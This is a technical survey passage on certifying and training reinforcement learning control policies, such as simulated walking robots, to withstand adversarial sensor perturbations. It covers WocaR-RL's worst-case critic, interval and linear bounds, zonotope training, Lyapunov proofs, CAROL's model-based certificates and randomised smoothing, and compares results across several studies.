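Let Q̲(s, a) be the average discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, while the best possible attacker perturbs every later observation. A Bellman operator updates an estimate of such a quantity from one step's reward and the estimate for the next state. Liang and colleagues define the worst-attack Bellman operator as

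(T̲Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ in A_adv(s′, π) of Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and A_adv(s′, π) is the reachable action set there. To evaluate a policy without an attack, one would use Q(s′, π(s′)) instead of the minimum. The minimum is taken over actions because the attacker cannot change s′ itself, only which reachable action the policy outputs.

They prove that the operator is a contraction. For any two estimates Q₁ and Q₂,

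max |T̲Q₁ − T̲Q₂| ≤ γ · max |Q₁ − Q₂|.

When the same update is applied to two estimates, the rewards cancel in the difference between the results. The minima of two functions over the same set differ by at most the largest gap between the functions on that set, and averaging over next states cannot enlarge this gap. Discounting by γ < 1 then shrinks it, so repeated updates converge to a single fixed point, Q̲, from any starting estimate. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates reduce the initial error to a hundredth of its original size.

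The formula needs only recorded transitions (s, a, s′ and the reward), which the agent already collects. It depends on the policy through A_adv, so one has to recompute that set whenever the policy changes.

### From the Gaussian mean to a worst action

WocaR-RL replaces the reachable set with the box around it. The deployed agent uses the Gaussian's mean as its action, so bounds on the mean enclose every action an attacker can cause. For the walker, the box is six torque intervals.

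A second critic network learns Q̲. For each recorded transition, gradient descent searches the box at s′ for the action with the lowest critic value. The training target is the observed reward plus γ times that value, and the critic is trained to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Liang and colleagues found that 50 descent steps were enough to reach a good solution. These steps took 1.68 seconds per batch of 128 and made up 18% of the total training time.

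WocaR-PPO, the PPO version of the method, replaces the advantage Â with

Â(s, a) + κ · Q̲(s, a)

and otherwise keeps PPO's objective, including the clipping that prevents large changes in probability. Suppose one action has an advantage of 2 and a worst-case value of −5, while another has an advantage of 1 and a worst-case value of 3. With κ = 0.8, their scores are −2 and 3.4, so training favours the second action. The weight κ starts at zero and rises to 0.8 on the smaller robots and 0.5 on Ant.

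WocaR-PPO also keeps SA-PPO's penalty on changes in the action, but multiplies it at each state by V(s) minus the lowest value of Q̲(s, a) over all actions. This weight is large where a bad action would greatly reduce the long-term reward, for example when the walker is about to fall.

### What the box adds to the attacker's options

The minimum may fall on an action in the box that the policy cannot output. In the earlier example, two torques are always equal and range from 0.1 to 0.3. If the machine has a single state and the reward at each step is 1 − 5|a₁ − a₂|, the policy earns 1 per step under any attack, but the minimum over the box is 0, at the unreachable corner (0.1, 0.3).

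| Actions considered | Lowest reward per step | Worst long-term reward at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable actions | 1 | 100 |
| Tightest box, [0.1, 0.3] for each torque | 0 | 0 |
| Looser box, [0, 0.4] for each torque | −1 | −100 |

The error is this large because the operator takes the minimum again at every step. If replacing the reachable set with a box lowers the minimum of Q̲ by at most δ in every state, it lowers the worst long-term reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ here.

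When the action bounds are looser in some states than in others, training steers the policy away from the states with loose bounds, even if an attack there would do no damage. Tighter bounds reduce this effect. An error that lowered every action's score equally would do little harm.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

Liang and colleagues present their estimate as a lower bound on the worst-case value. They contrast it with a learned attacker, which may be too weak and so make the policy look safer than it is.

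The claim holds for the exact fixed point over a box that encloses the reachable set. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so updating with the box never gives a higher value than updating with the reachable set. Repeated updates with the box, starting from the true Q̲, therefore never raise the values, and their limit is the fixed point for the box.

WocaR-PPO does not compute this fixed point. Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum and miss a worse action elsewhere in the box, which makes the training target too high. The critic is also an approximation fitted by minimising squared error, so it can end up above its target as easily as below. It has to estimate the value of actions that the agent may never have tried in that state, and a search for the lowest value tends to select actions whose value it underestimates. The value used in training can therefore be too high or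 too low, so it is not a guaranteed bound.

During training on the walker and Ant, the critic's estimates rose and fell roughly in line with the reward under PA-AD. But the curves cannot show whether the estimates were below the true worst case, because PPO normalises its rewards and the two quantities therefore had different scales. PA-AD is also only one trained attacker, so the reward under it may be above the worst case.

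One could avoid both the box and the search by joining the policy to the critic and using a backward pass to bound Q(s′, π(ŝ)) from below over all allowed ŝ. This bound would be sound for every reachable action and could preserve how torques vary together. It would still depend on the critic's accuracy, and relaxing the critic would make it somewhat looser.

### Which bounds did WocaR-PPO use?

The paper gives three accounts of how WocaR-PPO bounds the policy, and two of how it computes the action-change penalty.

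| Part of the paper | Bounds on the policy | Action-change penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix C.1 | IBP+backward from auto_LiRPA | Not described |
| Algorithm 1 | IBP | SGLD |
| Appendix D.1.1 | PGD | Convex relaxation |

IBP and IBP+backward both enclose every action an attacker can cause. PGD only searches for such actions, so a box built from its results could leave some out. Even the exact fixed point might then not be a lower bound on the worst long-term reward.

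WocaR-RL probably used PGD to search for the worst action within the action bounds, not to compute the bounds. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), who ran the original WocaR-RL code, describe IBP as supplying the bounds and PGD as finding the worst action between them.

That leaves IBP and IBP+backward. Appendix C.1 cites SA-PPO as the basis for its bounds, and SA-PPO's usual schedule starts with the backward pass and ends with plain IBP. If WocaR-PPO used the same schedule, both descriptions could be partly right.

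The released code differs from the paper in other ways. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), the code leaves out the state weights. It builds on ATLA's code, which builds on SA-PPO's, and inherits an incorrect implementation of SGLD. This error would affect the penalty but not the action bounds.

### Results in the original paper

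Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO on four simulated robots, with the same radii as earlier work. Their learning curves cover 20 random seeds. For the final comparison, they chose medium-performing agents from 30 trained ones and ran 50 episodes without an attack and 50 under each of five attacks: random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. They trained 100 SA-RL attackers and 100 PA-AD attackers and reported the lowest reward.

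| Robot | ε | No attack, PA-ATLA | No attack, WocaR-PPO | PA-AD, PA-ATLA | PA-AD, WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 6,289 | 6,032 | 3,840 | 4,269 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,449 | 3,616 | 2,521 | 2,579 |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 4,178 | 4,156 | 2,248 | 2,722 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,469 | 5,596 | 2,986 | 3,164 |

SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD to both policies on Hopper, although Liang and colleagues call PA-AD the strongest attack. SA-RL reduced PA-ATLA's reward to 1,529 and WocaR-PPO's to 2,390, so WocaR-PPO's advantage on Hopper is much larger under SA-RL than under PA-AD. On Ant, the gap of 178 between the two policies under PA-AD is smaller than the standard deviation of 364 across PA-ATLA's episodes.

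The one-step methods did worse under PA-AD. SA-PPO scored 2,512 on HalfCheetah, 856 on Hopper, 1,042 on the walker and −1,296 on Ant. RADIAL-PPO scored higher than SA-PPO on all four robots but well below WocaR-PPO.

WocaR-PPO also needed less training than PA-ATLA. On Hopper it took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, compared with 5.2 hours and 5 million steps for PA-ATLA. On Ant it took 8.7 hours and 7.5 million steps, compared with 12.3 hours and 10 million steps. When every method had only as many steps as WocaR-PPO, PA-ATLA's rewards under PA-AD fell to 3,085 on HalfCheetah, 2,032 on Hopper, 1,987 on the walker and 1,765 on Ant.

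SA-PPO took three hours on Hopper for the same 2 million steps, even though it has no second critic to train. A likely reason is that it computed its penalty with IBP+backward in these experiments. If Algorithm 1 is correct, WocaR-PPO used SGLD for the penalty and needed bounds only for the critic's targets.

In the ablations, removing the state weights or the penalty made the policies less robust, and a larger κ raised the reward under attack but lowered the reward without an attack. No experiment changes only the bounding method, so the results do not show whether IBP+backward trains a better WocaR-PPO policy than IBP. Liang and colleagues suggest a tighter relaxation only as a possible improvement.

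Computing time is not much of an obstacle to trying a slower bounding method. When Andam and colleagues reimplemented WocaR-PPO and trained it on HalfCheetah, training took 2.1 times as long as with ordinary PPO, but the relaxation accounted for only about 0.4% of that time. Bounds that took ten times as long to compute would have lengthened training by about 4%.

### Two later evaluations

Later tests gave much less favourable results. Nakanishi and colleagues ran the published code with the published settings, picked the median of eight training runs and evaluated it over 20 episodes per attack. Andam and colleagues used their own implementation, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 2 million training steps for every method. They left the action-change penalty out of WocaR-PPO and PA-ATLA to measure how each performs without it.

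The table gives the lowest reward under any of the attacks in each study.

| Robot | 2022, PA-ATLA | 2022, WocaR-PPO | 2025, PA-ATLA | 2025, WocaR-PPO | 2026, PA-ATLA without penalty | 2026, WocaR-PPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,840 | 4,269 | 3,235 | 1,566 | 1,934 | −89 |
| Hopper | 1,529 | 2,390 | 1,020 | 1,575 | 615 | 596 |
| Walker2D | 2,248 | 2,722 | 1,625 | 3,791 | 1,624 | 185 |
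| Ant | 2,986 | 3,164 | 2,700 | −637 | not reported | not reported |

In the 2025 tests, WocaR-PPO was clearly the most robust PPO method on the walker, but the least robust of the four robust PPO methods on HalfCheetah and Ant. The comparison is not entirely even, since PA-ATLA trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and WocaR-PPO trained for 2 million. Nakanishi and colleagues also ran WocaR-PPO without a memory layer, although they included one in other methods where the code allowed it. Liang and colleagues describe their own WocaR-PPO policies as having a memory layer.

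Stronger attacks explain part of the drop. Nakanishi and colleagues trained some attackers with PPO, as Liang and colleagues had done, and others with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. On Ant, the PPO version of PA-AD reduced WocaR-PPO's reward to 896, and the SAC version reduced it to −637. But the switch to SAC cannot explain the whole drop, because even the reward under the PPO version is far below the 3,164 in the original paper.

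Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. When they tested 432 PA-AD configurations against six kinds of robust policy, the most damaging 5% for one policy had little overlap with the most damaging 5% for another. A small set of attackers can therefore make a policy look robust because none of them works well against it.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) also found that training with WocaR-RL was unstable on Atari games, which have discrete actions. It suggested three possible causes but did not test them separately: inaccurate worst-case estimates in some states, small batches, and loose bounds from the low-compute relaxation.

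### Why the critic needs the action-change penalty

In the 2026 tests, SA-PPO's penalty alone gave more robust policies than WocaR-PPO's critic alone. With the penalty, the lowest rewards were 3,796 on HalfCheetah, 1,129 on Hopper and 401 on the walker. This may be because WocaR-PPO's policy update does not directly reward the policy for narrowing the bounds on its mean action. PPO treats the critic's value as a fixed score for an action the agent has already taken, so no gradient passes from that score back through the bounds.

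Without the penalty, the boxes may stay almost as wide as those of an ordinary policy. The critic's estimate then allows for an attacker choosing almost any action in every later state, so it becomes very low and reveals little about how the policy reacts to errors. In the 2026 tests without an attack, WocaR-PPO had the highest reward of the six robust methods on both HalfCheetah and the walker, which suggests that the critic had made these policies little more cautious than ordinary ones.

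The choice between SGLD and a relaxation for the penalty therefore matters here too, because only the relaxation narrows the box directly.

Theory also supports combining the two terms. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound on the difference between a policy's reward without an attack and its reward under the strongest attack. The first part of the bound falls as the policy chooses actions with a better worst-case advantage, which WocaR-RL's critic encourages. The second part grows with the average total variation distance between the attacked and unattacked action distributions, which SA-PPO's penalty limits. Reducing the first part alone does not guarantee a small difference in reward.

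The theorem multiplies the distance by 4R_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 40,000 R_max, so the theorem supports the combination but is far too loose to guarantee a useful reward. The paper also corrects the constant in SA-PPO's theorem, from about 19,800 R_max to 20,000 R_max at the same γ.

Andam and colleagues learn the weight of the robustness terms during training instead of doing the usual search over fixed weights. The weight rises while the policy misses a robustness target and falls once the policy meets it.

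### Other ways to estimate the worst case

Nakanishi and colleagues combined WocaR-RL's critic with SAC. Training went well at first but collapsed on all four robots as ε increased. Replacing IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds did not prevent the collapse, and this comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the bounding method. They suspect that the worst-case estimates keep falling as ε grows because the policy never faces an attacker while it is improving.

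Their own method, VALT-EPS, does not use action bounds. It runs PGD over the perturbed observations to search for the one where the critic assigns the policy's action the lowest value. Every action it considers is reachable, so the unreachable corners of a box do not affect the estimate. But the search may miss the worst perturbation, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

The fairest comparison is with SAC plus SA-PPO's penalty, because both methods use the same base algorithm. The lowest reward under any attack was:

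| Robot | SAC with penalty | VALT-EPS |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,026 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 2,947 | 3,212 |
| Walker2D | 5,180 | 3,442 |
| Ant | 68 | 1,487 |

Advis, which Andam and colleagues propose in their paper on importance sampling, keeps the bounds but removes the second critic. It computes the same pessimistic probability densities as RADIAL-PPO, divides each by the action's original density and multiplies the ratios over successive steps. The product determines how much a recorded run counts towards the estimated reward under attack. Training can then penalise the gap between this estimate and the ordinary reward.

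The product can shrink or grow very quickly. If an attack can reduce the density of a good action by 10% at every step, a run of 20 good actions keeps only 12% of its original weight. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each run and estimators with less variance, and raise ε gradually. The result is still an estimate, not a lower bound, because it comes from a sample of runs and uses a separate worst-case mean for each action. There may be no single perturbation that produces all of these means.

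Advis had the highest worst-case reward of the six methods on all three robots, with 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on the walker. RADIAL-PPO was close behind on HalfCheetah with 4,028, although it looks only one step ahead. On Hopper, Advis's extra robustness reduced its reward without an attack to 2,600, compared with 3,555 for SA-PPO's penalty. On the walker, Advis did better on average against the strongest 1% to 2% of attackers, but SA-PPO's penalty did better when the average included more of them.

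## From one bounded action to a whole episode

Bounds on the walker's torques cover only one time step. Over an episode, the effects of sensor errors can die out or build up, depending on how the walker and its policy respond to earlier deviations.

Suppose sensor errors alter a robot's action enough to push it at most 0.05 off course at each step. If the robot and its policy together halve any earlier deviation at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 0.1. If they instead enlarge it by a fifth, the deviation can reach 59 after 30 steps, even though the per-step limit is the same. When the walker is close to losing its balance, a small deviation can make it fall and lose most of the reward.

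### Why certified reward seemed out of reach

A certified reward is a guaranteed minimum for an episode's total reward under every allowed perturbation. Zhang and colleagues (2020) wrote that it is impossible to obtain one for most reinforcement learning tasks, although classifiers have an equivalent, the verified error. Their theorem linking action change to lost reward gives a bound that is far too loose to serve as a certified reward.

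With discrete actions, an episode's reward is certain if every action in it has a certificate, as in the paper's Pong tests. Each step without a certificate branches into the actions that remain possible. If n steps allow m actions each, finding the worst case takes mⁿ episodes (the paper has nᵐ, apparently a slip). Twenty such steps with three possible actions each would take about 3.5 billion episodes. Because Pong starts at random, even a fully certified episode covers only one of its possible starting conditions.

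With continuous actions, every step has infinitely many branches, so one would have to bound the reward and the next state over a whole range of actions. Zhang and colleagues considered most environments too complex for that, except very simple ones such as InvertedPendulum, and left the problem to later work. The worst-case critic in WocaR-RL estimates the long-term damage but does not bound it.

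### Carrying a box through known dynamics

If the robot's equations of motion are known, the same method can bound its future states step by step. It starts with a box of possible states, widens it by ε to cover the sensor error, and bounds the policy's actions over the wider box. It then bounds the next state over all the possible states and actions, which gives the next box, and repeats. If none of the boxes touches an unsafe region, the robot is safe through the last step computed. Adding up the lowest reward in each box gives a certified lower bound on the total reward over those steps.

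The difficulty is that the boxes tend to inflate. Consider a robot whose position x should stay at zero. The policy reads y, which differs from x by an error e of at most 0.1, and outputs the action

a = 1 − ½ReLU(y + 2).

The next position is x + a. While y is above −2, the ReLU is active and a = −½y, so the policy pushes the robot back towards zero.

The robot starts at exactly zero. After one step, its position lies within ±0.05. At the second step y lies within ±0.15, so the action lies within ±0.075, and adding the two ranges gives ±0.125. But the action can be 0.075 only if x is −0.05, so the two upper ends cannot occur together. The backward pass gives a = −½x − ½e, and adding x before taking any extremes leaves

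x + a = ½x − ½e,

which lies within ±0.075.

| Step | State and action bounded separately | Linear bound combined with the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| 2 | ±0.125 | ±0.075 |
| 4 | ±0.41 | ±0.094 |
| 6 | ±1.04 | ±0.098 |
| 8 | ±2.46 | ±0.0996 |

The last column is the true range. In the middle column, the action limits at every step are exact for the box they start from, so a tighter bounding method for the network would not help. All of the excess width comes from dropping the link between the state and the action. The coefficients of the linear bound keep this link, which makes them more useful than the final limits, but IBP alone does not provide them.

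Jafarpour and colleagues use this link for continuous-time systems and bound the network with full CROWN or CROWN-IBP. A state in such a system can leave the box only through one of its faces, so moving the upper limit on one coordinate requires knowing only how fast that coordinate can increase when it is at the limit.

They compare three ways of bounding the action:

- The "global" version uses the action limits for the whole box.
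- The "hybrid" version runs CROWN once on the whole box, then evaluates its linear bounds separately on each face.
- The "local" version runs CROWN again for every face.

Suppose a controller sets a robot's velocity to −½x and x starts between −1 and 1. The global version moves the upper face outwards at a speed equal to half the box's radius, because that is the highest velocity anywhere in the box. After ten seconds the radius is about 148. On the upper face itself the velocity is negative, so both other versions shrink the box, to a radius of about 0.007 after the same ten seconds.

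The main test used a simulated vehicle with four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The controller imitated a slower planner that steers around an obstacle, and auto_LiRPA computed the bounds. The hybrid and local versions gave boxes of similar size, much smaller than those from the global version. The hybrid took about as long as the global version and was much faster than the local one.

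For ReLU controllers, Jafarpour and colleagues also state that the local boxes always lie inside the hybrid ones, and the hybrid boxes inside the global ones. Their proof assumes that a smaller input box never makes CROWN's lines worse, which is not always true under the area rule. All three versions are still sound.

For linear dynamics, they add the effects of the dynamics and the controller before separating positive from negative coefficients, as in the small loop above. On a six-variable quadrotor model, this gave boxes very similar to those from an earlier specialised method.

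Some inflation remains with these improvements. At an unstable ReLU, the upper and lower lines have different slopes, so the state cancels only partly. Each new box also discards the dependencies between coordinates, which causes the wrapping effect over time. Jafarpour and colleagues limit both problems by splitting the box again at every time step, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. The walker is also harder to bound than a vehicle because its equations of motion change abruptly whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground.

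### Training with zonotopes

A zonotope is a set that can keep the links a box drops. It consists of a centre c and several direction vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, and contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with each β between −1 and 1.

Several coordinates can share the same β, so the set preserves the dependence between them. In the small loop, let β₁ and β₂ stand for the first two sensor errors, each divided by 0.1. The position is −0.05β₁ after one step and −0.025β₁ − 0.05β₂ after two, so the range after two steps is ±0.075, which is correct. An affine layer transforms a zonotope exactly. An activation function adds new directions to cover the error of its linear approximation, so the set takes more and more memory.

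Wendl, Koller and colleagues, in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use zonotopes in a version of DDPG. At each step they pass the set of possible observations through the actor to get a set of actions. The training loss penalises the logarithm of each action's range, so halving a wide range counts as much as halving a narrow one. A second version also passes the sets through the critic and penalises the range of values it outputs.

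The tests covered an inverted pendulum, a navigation task and two quadrocopter models, the larger with six state variables. Wendl and colleagues knew the equations of motion, so after training they could enclose all reachable states under repeated sensor errors and compute a guaranteed minimum return. The rewards in these tasks depend mainly on the distance to a target, so they could calculate this minimum from each set's width and the distance from its centre to the target.

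As the sensor error grew, the policies trained with sets kept higher guaranteed returns than those trained with ordinary DDPG or two kinds of adversarial training. The version that used sets only for the actor was the most cautious. It had the highest guaranteed returns at large errors but the lowest at small errors, and its quadrocopter flew more slowly and reached its target later.

Adversarial training gave guarantees close to those of ordinary DDPG. Policies trained against a particular attack did best against that attack, but this advantage did not extend to the whole set of possible errors. In the navigation task, some simulated paths of the ordinary policy hit an obstacle, while the entire reachable set of a policy trained with sets avoided it.

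Training the actor with sets took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary DDPG. Training the critic with sets as well took 4.2 to 5.3 times as long and needed much more memory, because the agent's stored experience then contains whole sets of actions. No experiment trained with IBP or IBP+backward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from zonotopes and how much from penalising the range of the actions at all. SA-DDPG also penalises that range, using simpler sets.

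### Proving stability without following the episode

For some tasks, one can avoid a long chain of boxes by proving that the system gets closer to its target at every step. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls after one step from every state in a region, and the system cannot leave the region, then it must approach the target. The proof covers only one step from each state in the region, but its conclusion holds for all later times.

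Network bounding methods can do this check by combining the policy, the equations of motion and V into a single graph and computing an upper bound on the change in V over an input box. If the upper bound is below zero, V falls everywhere in the box. If not, branch-and-bound can split the box and bound each part separately.

In the small loop, take V = |x| and consider positions between 0.2 and 1.9. Bounding V separately before and after the step shows only that it starts at 0.2 or more and ends at 1.85 or less, which doesn't prove that V decreases. With the linear bound, the next position is ½x − ½e, so the new V is at most ½x + 0.05. This is at least 0.05 below x throughout the range, so one calculation proves the decrease for every position in it. Separate bounds could also prove it if the range were split into pieces, but the pieces near x = 0.2 would have to be narrower than 0.05.

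The same argument works for negative positions. Once the robot is within 0.2 of the target, its next position is within 0.15, so it stays within 0.2. It may not reach zero exactly, because a sensor error of 0.1 can keep pushing it away. With persistent sensor errors, we can usually prove only that the system reaches a small region around the target and remains there.

Finding a suitable V is often the hard part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* trains V together with the controller, so training can change whichever one causes the proof to fail.

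A stability proof suits tasks such as hovering or balancing, where good performance means staying near one state, but it does not directly certify reward. A walking robot has no single target state, so a proof would have to show that it returns to a repeating gait, which is harder to express and verify.

### CAROL: a certificate from a learned model

Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as a black box, so there are no equations to pass a box through. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, replace them with a neural network that learns to predict the next state and reward. Their method, CAROL, then bounds the reward as follows:

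1. Choose a starting state at random.
2. Widen the current state box by ε and bound the policy's action over it.
3. Pass the state and action boxes through the learned model to bound the reward and the next state.
4. Widen both results by the model's estimated error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps and add up the lower limits on the reward.
6. Average the totals over many starting states.

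CAROL samples random effects in the environment and uses boxes to cover every sensor error. It therefore certifies an average over those effects and a worst case over attacks.

In the paper's example, a system starts at 1, its action equals the observed state, and both the reward and the average next state equal the state plus the action. Without sensor errors, the average total reward over two steps is 6. If each reading can be off by 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second action then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The total reward is therefore at least 4.

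That limit is exact because the state and the action both push the reward and the next state in the same direction. A stabilising policy normally pushes against the state, as in the small loop, and separate boxes for the state and the action then fail to capture how their effects cancel.

#### Training and certified results

CAROL adds a penalty to its training loss for the gap between the ordinary reward and its guaranteed minimum. It raises the penalty's weight while the gap is above a chosen limit and lowers it otherwise. Training uses IBP and looks only one step ahead, which makes each training step take about twice as long as in MBPO, the base algorithm. The final certificate uses CROWN, which gives tighter bounds.

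Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained with radii of 0.05 or 0.075 but computed the main certificates at 1/255, a radius 13 to 19 times smaller, because the bounds loosen quickly over many steps. CAROL's certified rewards were higher than MBPO's, and also higher than those of SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO when all the policies were certified with the same separately trained models.

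The certificates cover only short stretches of an episode. CAROL no longer gave good certified rewards at 10 steps on Ant and 20 steps on HalfCheetah, while a full episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The walker's certificates remained reasonable for longer under the assumption that the learned model was perfect, so model error was partly responsible for their decline.

CAROL did about as well under attack as the other robust methods. The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes, first without an attack and then under the MAD attack at the training radius.

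| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2D | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

MAD is a fairly weak attack, so these figures give little evidence about worst-case performance. They do show that a policy can be trained for a certificate without ruining its ordinary performance.

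#### What the certificate assumes about the model

CAROL's theorem requires that, for every state and action, the model's error stays below a limit ε_E with probability at least 1 − δ_E. It also assumes that random effects in the environment are Gaussian and do not depend on the state or action. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average reward under the strongest attack is at least

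R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ]·C.

Here R̂ is the average lower bound from N simulated runs of T steps, and Var is the variance of those bounds across runs. The first correction accounts for the limited number of runs. With 25 runs and 95% confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations.

The second correction allows for model errors larger than ε_E. The experiments used δ_E = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees that every box contains the true state with a probability of only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, after ten steps and 12% after twenty. The constant C limits how wrong the bound can be in the remaining cases. It depends on how sharply the policy, model and reward can change, and it can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

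The certified rewards in the paper are R̂ divided by the number of steps, without either correction. They are useful for comparing policies but are not the theorem's final lower bound. Yang and colleagues also estimated the model's error from recorded data, whereas the theorem requires a limit that holds for every state. An attack may drive the robot into unusual states, where the model had little training data and is most likely to be wrong.

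### Certifying reward by adding noise

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it, so an attacker can only shift the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the policy receives nearly the same distribution of observations as it would without the attack, and the distribution of episodes cannot change much. The method needs neither a model of the environment nor bounds on the network's layers.

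For noise with standard deviation σ and a shift of Euclidean length ε, the total variation distance between the two distributions of readings is

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 100, the average reward can fall by at most 100 times this distance. With σ = 0.05, a shift of 0.01 can cost at most 8 points, a shift of 0.05 at most 38 and a shift of 0.1 at most 68.

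One can therefore run many noisy episodes without an attack, estimate the average reward, and subtract the largest possible loss. The number of episodes is finite, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies only to the noisy policy, so the robot must use the noise in operation, even if this reduces its reward when there is no attack.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes a line of smoothing methods that also limit the attack differently, with ε bounding the combined perturbation over the whole episode. Kumar and colleagues (2021) proved that, for certification, one can treat the attacker as using this entire allowance on the first observation. A per-step radius gives the attacker far more freedom. Changing all 17 walker readings by 0.05 for 1,000 steps adds up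 to a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5. Covering this with smoothing would take noise several times larger than the normal spread of the readings, which would leave the policy with almost no usable information from them.

Smoothing therefore suits small or brief disturbances, while bounds on the network suit an error that may be present at every step.

Most of these certificates concern the average reward, which can hide rare disasters. In their September 2026 paper, Li, Panda and Xiang instead certify

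(1/β) log E[exp(β × total reward)], with β < 0.

This is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times the reward's variance. A policy that always earns 10 scores 10, but one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability scores only 5.7 at β = −0.1, even though its average is the same.

The certificate is the worst score over all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. This set includes some distributions that no attack could produce, but it also includes every one that an attack could, so the worst score is a valid lower limit. Finding it reduces to an optimisation over two numbers, which is solved with a small sample of noisy episodes. A larger sample then gives a limit with 99% confidence. The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation.

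The experiments used Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine replacement problem, all with discrete actions, although the basic smoothing argument also works for continuous ones. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than policies trained for average reward, especially when the attacker's budget was large. This held even when the certificate measured only the average. Too much risk aversion in training lowered the certified scores because the policies became overcautious.
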